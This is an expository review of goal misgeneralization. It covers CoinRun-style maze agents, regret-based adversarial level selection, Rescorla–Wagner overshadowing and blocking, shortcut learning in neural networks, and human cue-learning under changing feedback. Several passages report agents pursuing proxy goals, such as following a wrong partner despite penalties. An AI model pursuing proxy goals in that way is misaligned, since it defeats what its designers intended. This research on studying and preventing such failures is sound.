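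Made-up numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Assume the cheese is worth 1, the time it takes to reach it doesn't matter, and the mouse never runs into it by accident. In training, the cheese is away from the corner in 10 levels out of 1,000, so α = 0.01. In use, it is away from the corner in 95% of levels, so β = 0.95.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in use | Largest expected loss in any level |
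|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese half the time when it is not in the corner, and otherwise to the corner | 0.995 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.990 | 0.050 | 1 |

If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, all three mice are acceptable. A difference of 0.01 in training becomes a difference of 0.95 in use. Training that stops within 0.005 rules out the mouse that always goes to the corner but not the one that goes there half the time. In this example, the average loss on levels with the cheese away from the corner can be as large as ε/α. Designers can lower this limit by training more precisely or by including more of those levels.

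The second approach is harder when the designers don't know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that does not require them to know the proxy goal in advance. It uses regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets in a level and the most that any policy could get there. A separate program, called the adversary, searches for the mix of levels on which the current policy has the most regret. Training aims to make the policy's largest regret as small as possible, an objective called minimax expected regret.

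The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only levels with the cheese away from the corner, even though these made up just 1% of the original mix. The mouse's regret in those levels is 1, as the last column of the table shows. Under this objective, a policy within 0.02 of the best can lose at most 0.02 on average in any level, so only the cheese-seeking mouse is acceptable.

This is the idea behind Theorem 2. Any policy within ε of the best on minimax expected regret is also within ε of the best average reward in use, whatever the value of α. The proof is that the levels met in use are one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret on them can't exceed its largest regret over all mixes. That largest regret is at most ε, because a policy that sees the whole level can in principle have zero regret everywhere.

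Looking for the levels with the lowest reward would not work, because the adversary can choose levels where the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Every policy scores 0 there, so the mouse learns nothing. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible score on those levels is also 0, which makes the regret 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for the lowest reward in one of their mazes, in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

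The guarantee is weaker when the policy cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two situations look identical but call for opposite actions, and the best compromise has a regret of 0.3. Nothing in training then pushes regret below 0.3 in other situations, so the policy could lose up to that much even where a perfect choice was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 2 that adds this kind of gap to ε, and suggest that refining the objective could remove it. Lens-model studies usually involve hidden information, so the version of the theorem without the gap fits CoinRun better than it fits the banana shop.

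### How regret-based training did in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three simple maze games. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese is usually on a dish that can be anywhere, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In *Keys and Chests*, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1.

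Agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests* until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In *Cheese on a Dish*, 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is evidently not a general rule. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and were good at reaching the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

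Training for longer helped a little. In *Cheese on a Dish* with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when ordinary training continued past its usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since more training should reduce ε. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

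The regret-based methods kept a store of levels on which the agent had high regret and trained on those more often. The simpler method could only replay levels that had already turned up. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also made altered copies of them, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In most cases, the store ended up with far more distinguishing levels than the original mix. All the regret-based methods generalized correctly in *Cheese in the Corner* when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer.

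The best results came from ACCEL with the exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze. That version was robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But outside simple mazes, the best possible score usually can't be computed, so the adversary has to estimate it. The researchers estimated it as the highest reward the agent had obtained on that level.

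In *Keys and Chests* this estimate failed badly, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high score there by chance. If it has never done well there, the estimate of the best score is too low. The estimated regret is then also too low, and the adversary passes over the levels that would reveal the agent's misgeneralization.

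The regret-based methods also stopped working when distinguishing levels became too rare to find, though how rare depended on the method. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not move the cheese or alter the number of keys and chests, so if there were no distinguishing levels at the start, ACCEL had none to copy. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL succeeded even with α at 0. The researchers also tested agents on a single *Cheese in the Corner* maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions, and some agents that usually found it still missed it in certain places.

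### What the remedy takes for granted

The strongest evidence for this view is that changing the environment often fixes the problem. The students in Mumpower and Hammond's study learned their partners' rules once they saw uncorrelated cues, and CoinRun agents mostly went for the coin once its position varied in a few training levels. But a designer may not always be able to make such a change.

Training on the distinguishing situations helps only if the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in just these rare cases. In a maze, a designer can easily reward the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. A correct reward is harder to get from people, who may never have thought about the unusual case or may be relying on the same cue as the system. If a rater rewarded the mouse for reaching the empty corner,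 regret-based training would make the problem worse, because it would select more of those levels and reinforce the wrong goal.

Designers don't need to know the proxy goal, but the adversary must also be able to reach the levels that expose it. ACCEL succeeded without any distinguishing levels to start from because the researchers had let it move the cheese. A designer who had never considered that the cheese might move could easily have left that option out, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover situations outside the set of possible levels. This is a serious limit for real-world systems, where the changes that cause trouble are often ones nobody listed.

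The explanation is also incomplete, because data that fit two goals equally well cannot explain why the agent learned one of them. Under Theorem 1, training could stop at a proxy-seeking policy, but it could also stop at the policy that goes to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that having a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training is necessary for goal misgeneralization but not sufficient. They also report that their agents behaved the same way across ten random seeds. If the ambiguity in the training levels were the whole explanation, one might expect some of those agents to have gone for the coin.

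*Cheese on a Dish* shows the gap most clearly. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones. When they marked the dish in only one grid, ordinary training became fairly robust, even with very few distinguishing levels. The mazes, the rewards and the share of distinguishing levels stayed the same, so the difference must have come from how easily the agent could pick up each cue.

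## Second view: the learner favors some cues over others

On the second view, what happened in *Cheese on a Dish* is typical. When several cues fit the training equally well, the learner relies on the one it picks up most easily. It may do so even when a less obvious cue is more valid.

### Overshadowing and blocking

If a tone and a light both come on before every electric shock, a rat could learn to fear either one. *Emotional Overshadowing* (Zhu, Radulescu and Bennett, 2024) describes an experiment in which Mackintosh varied how loud the tone was. Rats that heard a loud tone mostly associated the shock with the tone, and rats that heard a quiet one mostly associated it with the light. This effect, which Pavlov had already described, is called overshadowing. The animal learns more about the more salient cue (the one that attracts more attention) and less about the other.

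Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule that accounts for this. Each cue has a strength, V, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when it meets the cue. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by:

**ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)**

Here λ is the outcome, usually 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The difference between them is the prediction error. Sosa and Treviño (2026) explain in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* that α reflects the cue, including its salience, while β reflects the outcome. Their product is the learning rate for that cue.

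Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 for the tone and 0.1 for the light. Both cues start with an associative strength of zero, and the shock follows every time.

| After trial | Tone | Light | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.216 |
| Many | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

The tone gains three times as much as the light on every trial, so it ends up with 0.75 of the total and the light with 0.25. Trained alone, the light would have reached 0.88 after 20 trials and approached 1 with more. The rat can learn about the light, but when the two cues are trained together, the tone removes most of the error before the light can gain much.

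Blocking, which Kamin described, depends on the order of training. The rat first learns about the tone alone, until the tone's strength is 1. The experimenter then adds the light, and the shock still follows. The prediction error is now zero, so the light gains 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 0. A brighter light would have a higher learning rate but would still gain nothing. If the first stage had stopped when the tone was at 0.9, the two cues would have split the remaining 0.1, with 0.025 going to the light.

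Blocking has other explanations. *PALMS* (2026), which presents software for simulating theories of conditioning, simulates a blocking experiment with both the Rescorla–Wagner rule and an extended version of Mackintosh's model. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also used outside animal research. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reviews its use in research on how people learn categories and judge correlations.

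The same explanation might apply to CoinRun. An agent that has learned to go right gets the coin every time, so it has no errors from which to learn about the coin.

However, under this rule salience decides which cue the learner favors in the long run only when the cues predict equally well. Suppose the rat with strengths of 0.75 for the tone and 0.25 for the light now gets the cues separately, and the shock follows only the light. One trial with the tone lowers its strength by 0.225, and one trial with the light raises its strength by 0.075. If such trials continue and β stays the same, the light ends up near 1 and the tone near 0, however loud the tone is. With small learning rates, the rule settles close to the weights that a regression would give, as long as no cue exactly duplicates a combination of the others. Salience then affects how long the learner takes to reach them. We need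 different evidence to show that learners stick with an easy cue when a better one is available.

### Salience and expectation in people

Zhu and colleagues tested overshadowing in people, using emotional pictures as the salient cues. Participants saw "flashcards" with two pictures on them and guessed which of two shapes was on the back. Each card was shown 30 times, with the same shape on the back 80% of the time. The two pictures on a card always appeared together, so they were equally valid cues. Afterwards, participants estimated how strongly each picture, shown alone, went with each shape.

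When one picture was emotional and the other neutral, people formed a stronger association with the emotional one, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. The effect appeared in a first group of 44 people and in a preregistered replication with 168, where it was less than half as large. It did not appear on cards that paired a pleasant picture with an unpleasant one. Overshadowing in people is also less regular than the rule suggests. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, note that many factors change how strongly cues compete, and even in which direction.

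Expectations can matter too, even when the feedback contradicts them. *The True Nature of the Congruence-Incongruence Effect and Varying Learning Trajectories*, by Scholten, describes two experiments with 258 people in total. In the first, participants used four faces to predict whether the outcome would be "truth" or "lie". The more trustworthy-looking faces went with truth for some participants and with lies for others. The group for whom they went with lies was less accurate and took longer to settle on a good strategy, even though the faces were equally informative for both groups. The second experiment tested whether this effect was about trust or whether people find it easier to link a pleasant cue with a pleasant outcome. Scholten's summary gives a clear result only for the first experiment, so that question remains open.

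People also learn some kinds of relation more easily than others. In a 1965 experiment listed in Holzworth's bibliography, Björkman asked twelve-year-olds to learn how the length of one line depended on the length of another. The children learned better, and did better on lengths they had not practiced, when the two lengths rose together than when one rose as the other fell. In 1966, Azuma and Ochiai compared a cue that gave the exact answer on a fixed share of trials with a cue that only rose and fell with the answer. Students found the first kind clearly easier to detect, although the researchers had controlled how useful each cue was.

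People can still take validity into account. Summers (1962), also in Holzworth's bibliography, gave ninth-graders three visual cues that differed in validity, and found that they used the cues in proportion to their validity throughout. In Scholten's first experiment, expectation seems mainly to have slowed people down. This is consistent with feedback overriding a learner's preferences, at least while the feedback continues.

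### Easy and reliable features in neural networks

Researchers call this kind of reliance in neural networks shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that it may be common to biological and artificial learners. One advantage of studying networks rather than rats is that researchers can change how easy a feature is to pick up while keeping its validity fixed.

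Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, did this with artificial data. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two features. The "core" feature alone indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature did so no more often. The researchers call this rate predictivity, a form of cue validity. They then made the shortcut more available, meaning easier to extract, by scaling up its signal in the input. Some reliance on the shortcut can be sensible, so they measured bias as how much more the network relied on it than the statistically optimal classifier did.

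When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while networks with only linear units had relatively little. An image-recognition network showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the class. It relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more reliable. This is stronger evidence for the second view than overshadowing is, because the training data did favor the better cue.

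Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions. Linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available. This calculation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, which could be tiny near that threshold.

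Lim, Kim and Moon found that even linear networks can be biased (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, 2026). The earlier proof assumed that examples in the same group are nearly identical. Lim and colleagues let them vary and found that larger groups then have more influence on the trained network. In the simplest case, where the group centers are all one unit from the origin and at right angles to each other, a group's influence is π/(σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the variance within groups. For groups that make up 95% and 5% of the data, a variance of 1 gives influences of 0.49 and 0.05, while a variance of 0.001 gives nearly equal influences of 1.00 and 0.98. The environment is partly responsible for this kind of bias, since the imbalance is in the data.

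Lim and colleagues also measured availability in photographs of birds and of celebrities. The labels a network had wrongly learned were more available to the network than the true labels, although they were less predictive. But the researchers identified the wrong labels from the network's mistakes on test data, so their result helps explain a shortcut after the fact and doesn't show that anyone could have spotted it beforehand. They also warn that their measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

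A simpler clue is how much a feature varies in the raw data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features with the most variance. In a set of handwritten digits that were mostly red for one class and green for the other, color accounted for about 25% of the total variance.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over photographs of ten kinds of object. The correct label was always the object, and the researchers chose how often the texture matched it. They then tested each learner on pictures where the texture did not match the object.

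| Learner | Texture matched the object in training | Answered by object | Answered by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on fixed image features | 10% | 57% | 5% |
| Simple classifier on fixed image features | 75% | 45% | 29% |
| Whole network trained on the pictures | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Whole network trained on the pictures | 75% | 9% | 75% |

With ten classes, a 10% match is no better than chance. At a 75% match, the texture was wrong a quarter of the time and the object was always right, for both kinds of learner. The simple classifiers still relied mostly on the object, while the whole networks relied mostly on the texture. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the simple classifiers' fixed features came from networks already trained on other images, whereas the whole networks had to learn to recognize objects from scratch and weren't very good at it. That is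 still a difference between learners, and it affected which cue they used.

The match rate mattered a great deal for both kinds of learner, so these results also support the first view. For the simple classifiers, the effect held whether the texture was faint or strong.

### Color against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way (n = 102). This looks like a simple preference for color over shape.

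Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They first noticed that shrinking the original images before the agent saw them made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

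Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. This is probably because of how the agent receives colors. An image reaches it as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid. A green line would look much the same as the goal to an agent that used the green grid.

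To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over a red line. Much of the apparent preference for color or shape was thus an arbitrary choice of grid, but other factors also mattered, since one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

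The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. All the agents had the same design and kind of training, so a general tendency of the learner can't explain why this one was different. An account of what the learner favors therefore has to include chance. Testing one trained agent may also be a poor guide to what another will do after identical training with a new seed.

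### Earlier goals and later ones

Brown and Young also used mazes, but they studied how one stage of training affects the next, which is a separate question from whether the resulting preferences amount to a goal. Their agents saw an 8 × 8 maze as an image and got a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, with a small penalty for every other step. They first trained twelve agents on one object each, covering three colors and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent further, each on one of eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. Their first analysis covered these 108 agents, and the second added agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298.

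Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 test pairs, which included a color and two shapes that had never appeared as goals. The researchers fitted chess-style scores to these choices, and the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. That figure covers the larger set of agents and excludes near-ties, where the rates at which the agent chose the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

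Shape generally mattered more than color to these agents. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses were the most salient feature and black was the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Both this study and the one by Ramanauskas and Şimşek used networks of the same broad type, and such networks don't always favor shape or always favor color. Which features an agent learns easily depends on the picture as well as the network.

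Brown and Young found three effects of training in stages. First, agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. Second, when the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more. Third, when the goals shared a feature, agents also valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have, which looks very much like blocking.

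The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces all three. The table below uses made-up learning rates, 0.3 for the cross and 0.1 each for red and the diamond, and each stage runs until the error is zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

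In the third row, the diamond keeps its 0.50 during the second stage because the rule changes only the cues that are present. The cross gets 0.75 when it comes first but half that when it comes second, because red has already reduced the error by half. Brown and Young found similar order effects in their agents, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

Their own model, which they call latent policy gradients, describes an agent with ten hidden numbers, w, instead of the 4.8 million in its network. The value of an object is v = φ·Sw, where φ lists the object's features and S is a table of how salient each feature is. During training on a goal with no distractor present, the hidden numbers move in the direction

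**(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ**

where p is the modeled probability that the agent reaches the goal, and τ is a constant that limits how strongly the agent comes to value it. The first factor does the job of the prediction error. Since v adds up the values of all the goal's features, they share one error, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The last factor does the job of α. The middle one affects only the speed. One real difference is that S can link features, so training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another.

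Brown and Young fitted 57 settings to all 298 agents at once. The table shows how far the model's predicted choices were from the real ones, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted the settings to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error when predicting two stages from one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
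| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier training clearly matters, since the model that uses only the last stage does much worse. But the order of the stages makes little difference in the first column, perhaps partly because only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the first analysis had goals with exactly one feature in common, the case where order should matter most. Order helps more when the model has to predict a kind of training that wasn't in its data. The study gives good evidence that old goals persist and weaker evidence that blocking has much effect on what agents end up doing.

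### How far the learner explains the reliance

Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single random seed, in one kind of maze, using one algorithm and one network design. They argue that having so many related agents partly makes up for this. That seems reasonable for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to distrust the examples of individual agents. Nobody has shown that a rule with ten hidden numbers would work for a large language model. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) borrows the Rescorla–Wagner rule to describe how language models weigh different parts of their input, but presents this as an analogy.

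A learner's preferences can also be hard to separate from its environment. Sosa and Treviño point out that salience is partly learned. In one study they describe, rats reared up towards a light the first few times it came on, then gradually stopped when nothing followed. When food followed, they turned towards the light more. A preference that seems built in may therefore be left over from an earlier environment in which the cue was useful. The same could be true of people who expect those with trustworthy-looking faces to tell the truth, or of a network that has already been trained on millions of photographs.

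Preferences can also change quickly. Park and colleagues took the whole networks that had trained with uninformative textures and trained them further on pictures where the texture was a very good guide. When the object and texture disagreed, the networks had gone by the texture 7% of the time before this further training. They did so 83% of the time after one pass through the new data, and always after 48 passes. This doesn't contradict blocking, even though the networks had learned about objects first, because they had been right about only 31% of the conflicting pictures before the change and so still had plenty of error that using the texture could reduce.

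## Third view: nothing corrects the reliance after the change

Park and colleagues' networks switched cues because the researchers kept training them. Many learners get no such training once they are in use. On the third view, a bad reliance lasts mainly because the learner never gets feedback on its mistakes. With that feedback, it would drop the cue. The view explains why the reliance continues but does little to explain how it began.

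The argument for this view is that learning requires feedback. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, for instance, an animal can learn from an error only if it finds out what happened. A shopper who buys bananas for a neighbor and never hears how they were could go on choosing by color for years.

Relying on a cue can also keep a learner from seeing evidence against it. Suppose the shop adds a green variety that is just as ripe as the yellow one. A shopper who buys only yellow bananas never tastes a green one, so every banana she eats seems to confirm her rule.

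An AI system can be worse off than either shopper, because developers often stop adjusting a network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) when training ends. After that, the weights stay the same however often the system fails. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall had fixed weights.

If the view is right, people should recover from a change when feedback continues and stay stuck when it stops. Psychologists have tried both.

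### When feedback continues

Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) had 29 nurses predict a number from three cues and showed them the right answer after each of 200 trials. The cues had weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the first 100 trials, and 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for the rest. The nurses' own weights were in the right order within the first 20 trials, but after the switch they were not in the right order until the third block of 20. Holzworth summarizes this experiment and most of the other early ones in this section.

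They did recover, but it took them longer than learning the task in the first place. The order of the weights is a fairly strict test of recovery, though. If the cues were uncorrelated and had equal spread, a nurse's matching (G) would have fallen from 1 to 0.2 if she kept the old weights, but weighting all three cues equally would already have brought it back to 0.77.

Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha (1973) gave 180 students a single cue, whose validity fell from 0.895 to 0.634 for some and rose from 0.634 to 0.895 for others. Before the change, utilization roughly matched validity in both groups. Afterwards, utilization was well above 0.634 among students whose cue had got worse, and below 0.895 among those whose cue had got better. Students who started with a validity of 0.634 had roughly matched it, so the first group's excess reliance probably came from what they had learned before the change.

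However, the excess may have done the students little harm. With one cue and no useful residual, achievement is validity times consistency. A student whose consistency matched the validity of 0.634 would have an achievement of 0.634 × 0.634 = 0.40, while one whose consistency stayed at 0.895 would get 0.57. The old habit could still have made the guesses too extreme, which a correlation doesn't measure. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that carrying over a habit hurts people's judgments, though it is good evidence that habits carry over.

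In two experiments with 64 students in all, Brehmer and Lindberg (1972) found that students adjusted faster when a cue became less dependable than when it became more dependable. The size of the change made no reliable difference. Summers (1969) had 120 students learn a three-cue task and then changed the cues, the rule, or both. The initial drop in performance and the speed of improvement both depended on what had changed.

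*Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) reported three more experiments. People responded to both abrupt and gradual changes in how the cues related to the outcome, and there was no sign that they handled the two differently.

They also fitted two kinds of learning model to the results. In a local model, a person predicts each outcome from similar past cases. In a global model, which they called the Bayesian Linear Filter, the person learns one overall relation between cues and outcome and revises it as evidence comes in. Both kinds fitted the first two experiments. They designed the third experiment to separate the models, and its results favored global learning.

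This affects how far a correction spreads. After buying several disappointing pale yellow bananas, a shopper who learns globally would trust color less for every banana, including bright yellow ones. A shopper who learns locally would become wary only of pale yellow bananas.

The result that is hardest to reconcile with the third view comes from an experiment that gave some people full feedback. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, had 525 people choose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 250 points. The other paid either 500 or nothing, and its chance of paying 500 rose by one percentage point per trial for some people, fell by the same amount for others, and stayed at 50% for the rest. Some people saw only the payoff of the button they chose, while others saw the payoffs of both, so they could see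 a button improve even if they were avoiding it.

When the risky button got worse, people moved away from it about as fast as its chances fell. When it got better, they stuck with the safe button well past the halfway point, when the risky one became the better bet, even with full feedback. Overall, they chose the risky button 55% of the time when it was getting worse and 35% when it was getting better, although it was the better choice for about half the trials in both cases.

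Dislike of risk may explain part of that gap. When the chances stayed at 50%, the two buttons were worth the same on average, but people chose the risky one only 44% of the time with full feedback and 38% without it. The task also involved choosing between options rather than judging by cues. Still, people with full feedback could see the improvement on the screen on every trial, so lack of information cannot explain why they were slow to act on it. Konstantinidis and colleagues' models suggest that memory matters. People who relied more on recent experience adapted better, whichever way the button changed.

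### When feedback stops

A learned reliance doesn't seem to fade by itself. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) taught 144 students to use a cue with a validity of 0.43 or 0.89. They retested some immediately, some after a day and some after a week, and found no forgetting. When they stopped giving feedback to 96 high school students in a 1971 experiment, the correlation between cue and judgment rose. The students had begun to change their judgments more for the same change in the cue.

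Bauer (1971) saw the same increase in people who only made predictions, but it was clear only after a week's gap. When people had also estimated how often the events occurred, their predictions moved towards those estimates instead. One plausible reason for the increase is that feedback on an unpredictable task keeps causing people to depart from the rule they are using. When the feedback stops, they can apply the rule more consistently, whether or not it still works.

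Björkman (1971) combined a lack of feedback with an actual change. First, 80 students learned to predict one of two events from one of two cues. Half then had to predict the cue from the event instead. The two probabilities can differ. For example, nearly all the ripe bananas in a shop might be yellow even if only half the yellow ones are ripe. Students who got feedback adapted to the reversed task. Björkman's results suggest that, without feedback, people don't properly distinguish the two probabilities and carry their old answers over.

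This is the closest human parallel to a deployed model with fixed weights, and it supports the third view fairly well. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar case, in which an agent trained in a small grid world gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward for colliding with monsters. Shields gave no reward, but they protected the agent and destroyed any monster that ran into it. Monsters were present for nearly all of each 25-step training episode, so collecting shields was sensible.

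The agent then ran for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. They had experienced stretches without monsters while their weights could still change, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

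### An agent that could see its own losses

An agent with fixed weights can still, in principle, change course during a task if it has a memory and can observe how well it is doing. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents had both.

The agent had to visit colored spheres in a 3D world full of obstacles. Each episode had its own correct order, which the agent did not know at the start. It gained reward for reaching the right next sphere and lost reward for reaching a wrong one. In training, it was sometimes accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order but might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

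The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a terrible order. The agent followed it anyway and kept collecting penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have scored about 0 or 1.

The agent could tell that it was being penalized, because its past rewards were among its observations. A sensible policy would have been to follow the partner to the first wrong sphere or two, notice the penalty, and start exploring alone. The agent had the skill to get around by itself, but it kept following the partner.

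This rules out the simplest version of the third view, that the learner persists only because it cannot tell that anything is wrong. But a reward can affect an agent in two ways. During training, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights. Afterwards, the reward is just another input to the agent, like the color of a sphere, and it affects behavior only if the agent has learned to respond to it.

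This agent had probably never needed to treat a penalty as a sign that its partner was wrong, since its training partners were always right. If so, the first view explains why the agent ignored the evidence, and the third explains why it kept ignoring it. The second view may apply too, because training also rewarded the network for predicting the partner's position, which would have made the partner an easy cue to use. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

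Continual learning also doesn't guarantee a timely correction. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earned reward by chopping down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent improved, it cleared nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and the trees and its rewards recovered. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees, which left it nothing to learn from.

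### Right answers and explanations

All of these learners had either outcome feedback or no feedback. Task information might correct a reliance faster, because a learner who is told how the cues relate to the target does not have to infer it from a series of noisy cases.

Todd and Hammond (1965) compared two kinds of feedback. They showed 72 students cards with a circle, a line across it and a pointer on its edge. The size of the circle and the positions of the line and pointer were cues to a number on the back. One group saw the number after each guess. A second group got information that let them compare their reliance on each cue with its validity, and a third got both. The comparison helped more than the right answers did, and adding the answers brought no further benefit.

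Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) found that, among 30 students, those who received both task information and outcome feedback did worse than they would have with the information alone. Extra evidence can do harm when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a greengrocer has told a shopper exactly how far to trust each cue, and the next banana is bad by chance. If she adjusts her rule to fit that banana, she makes the rule worse. Hammond and Summers (1972) argued that poor performance often comes from applying knowledge inconsistently.

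In a more realistic task, Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) asked 12 experienced students to judge the achievement of 30 others from five test results. The judges were substantially more accurate when they knew the validity of each test. Telling them how they had been using the tests gave no extra benefit.

In one of the largest experiments, however, Castellan (1974) tested 972 students and found that none of the added types of feedback helped. Periodic messages about the validity of the cues, the students' own use of them, or both made performance worse. The cues and answers in this task had only two values each, and the students also saw the right answer every time. It may be hard to use a correlation coefficient to choose better between two options, especially while also seeing the outcomes.

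Karelaia and Hogarth measured how much people improved with learning in 163 task environments, with an average of about 100 learning trials. The product of G and Rₛ rose by 0.35 when people had task information and by 0.28 when they had no feedback. The raw gap is small and the groups started at different levels, so it should be interpreted with some caution, but task information still had a benefit after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for starting level and other task features. They found no evidence that outcome feedback helped, and they reported no corresponding benefit of task information for achievement itself.

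This is a problem for the third view as usually stated, because if people learn little from being told the right answers, telling them more right answers after a change may not help much. It doesn't refute the view, because the averages come mostly from tasks that stayed the same, and the nurses in Peterson's experiment clearly used their feedback to reorder the cues.

To provide task information, someone has to know how the cues relate to the target now, and outdated information will do more harm than good. A general warning may be of little use. Dudycha and colleagues varied how much they told students about the shift in validity, and the amount had no systematic effect.

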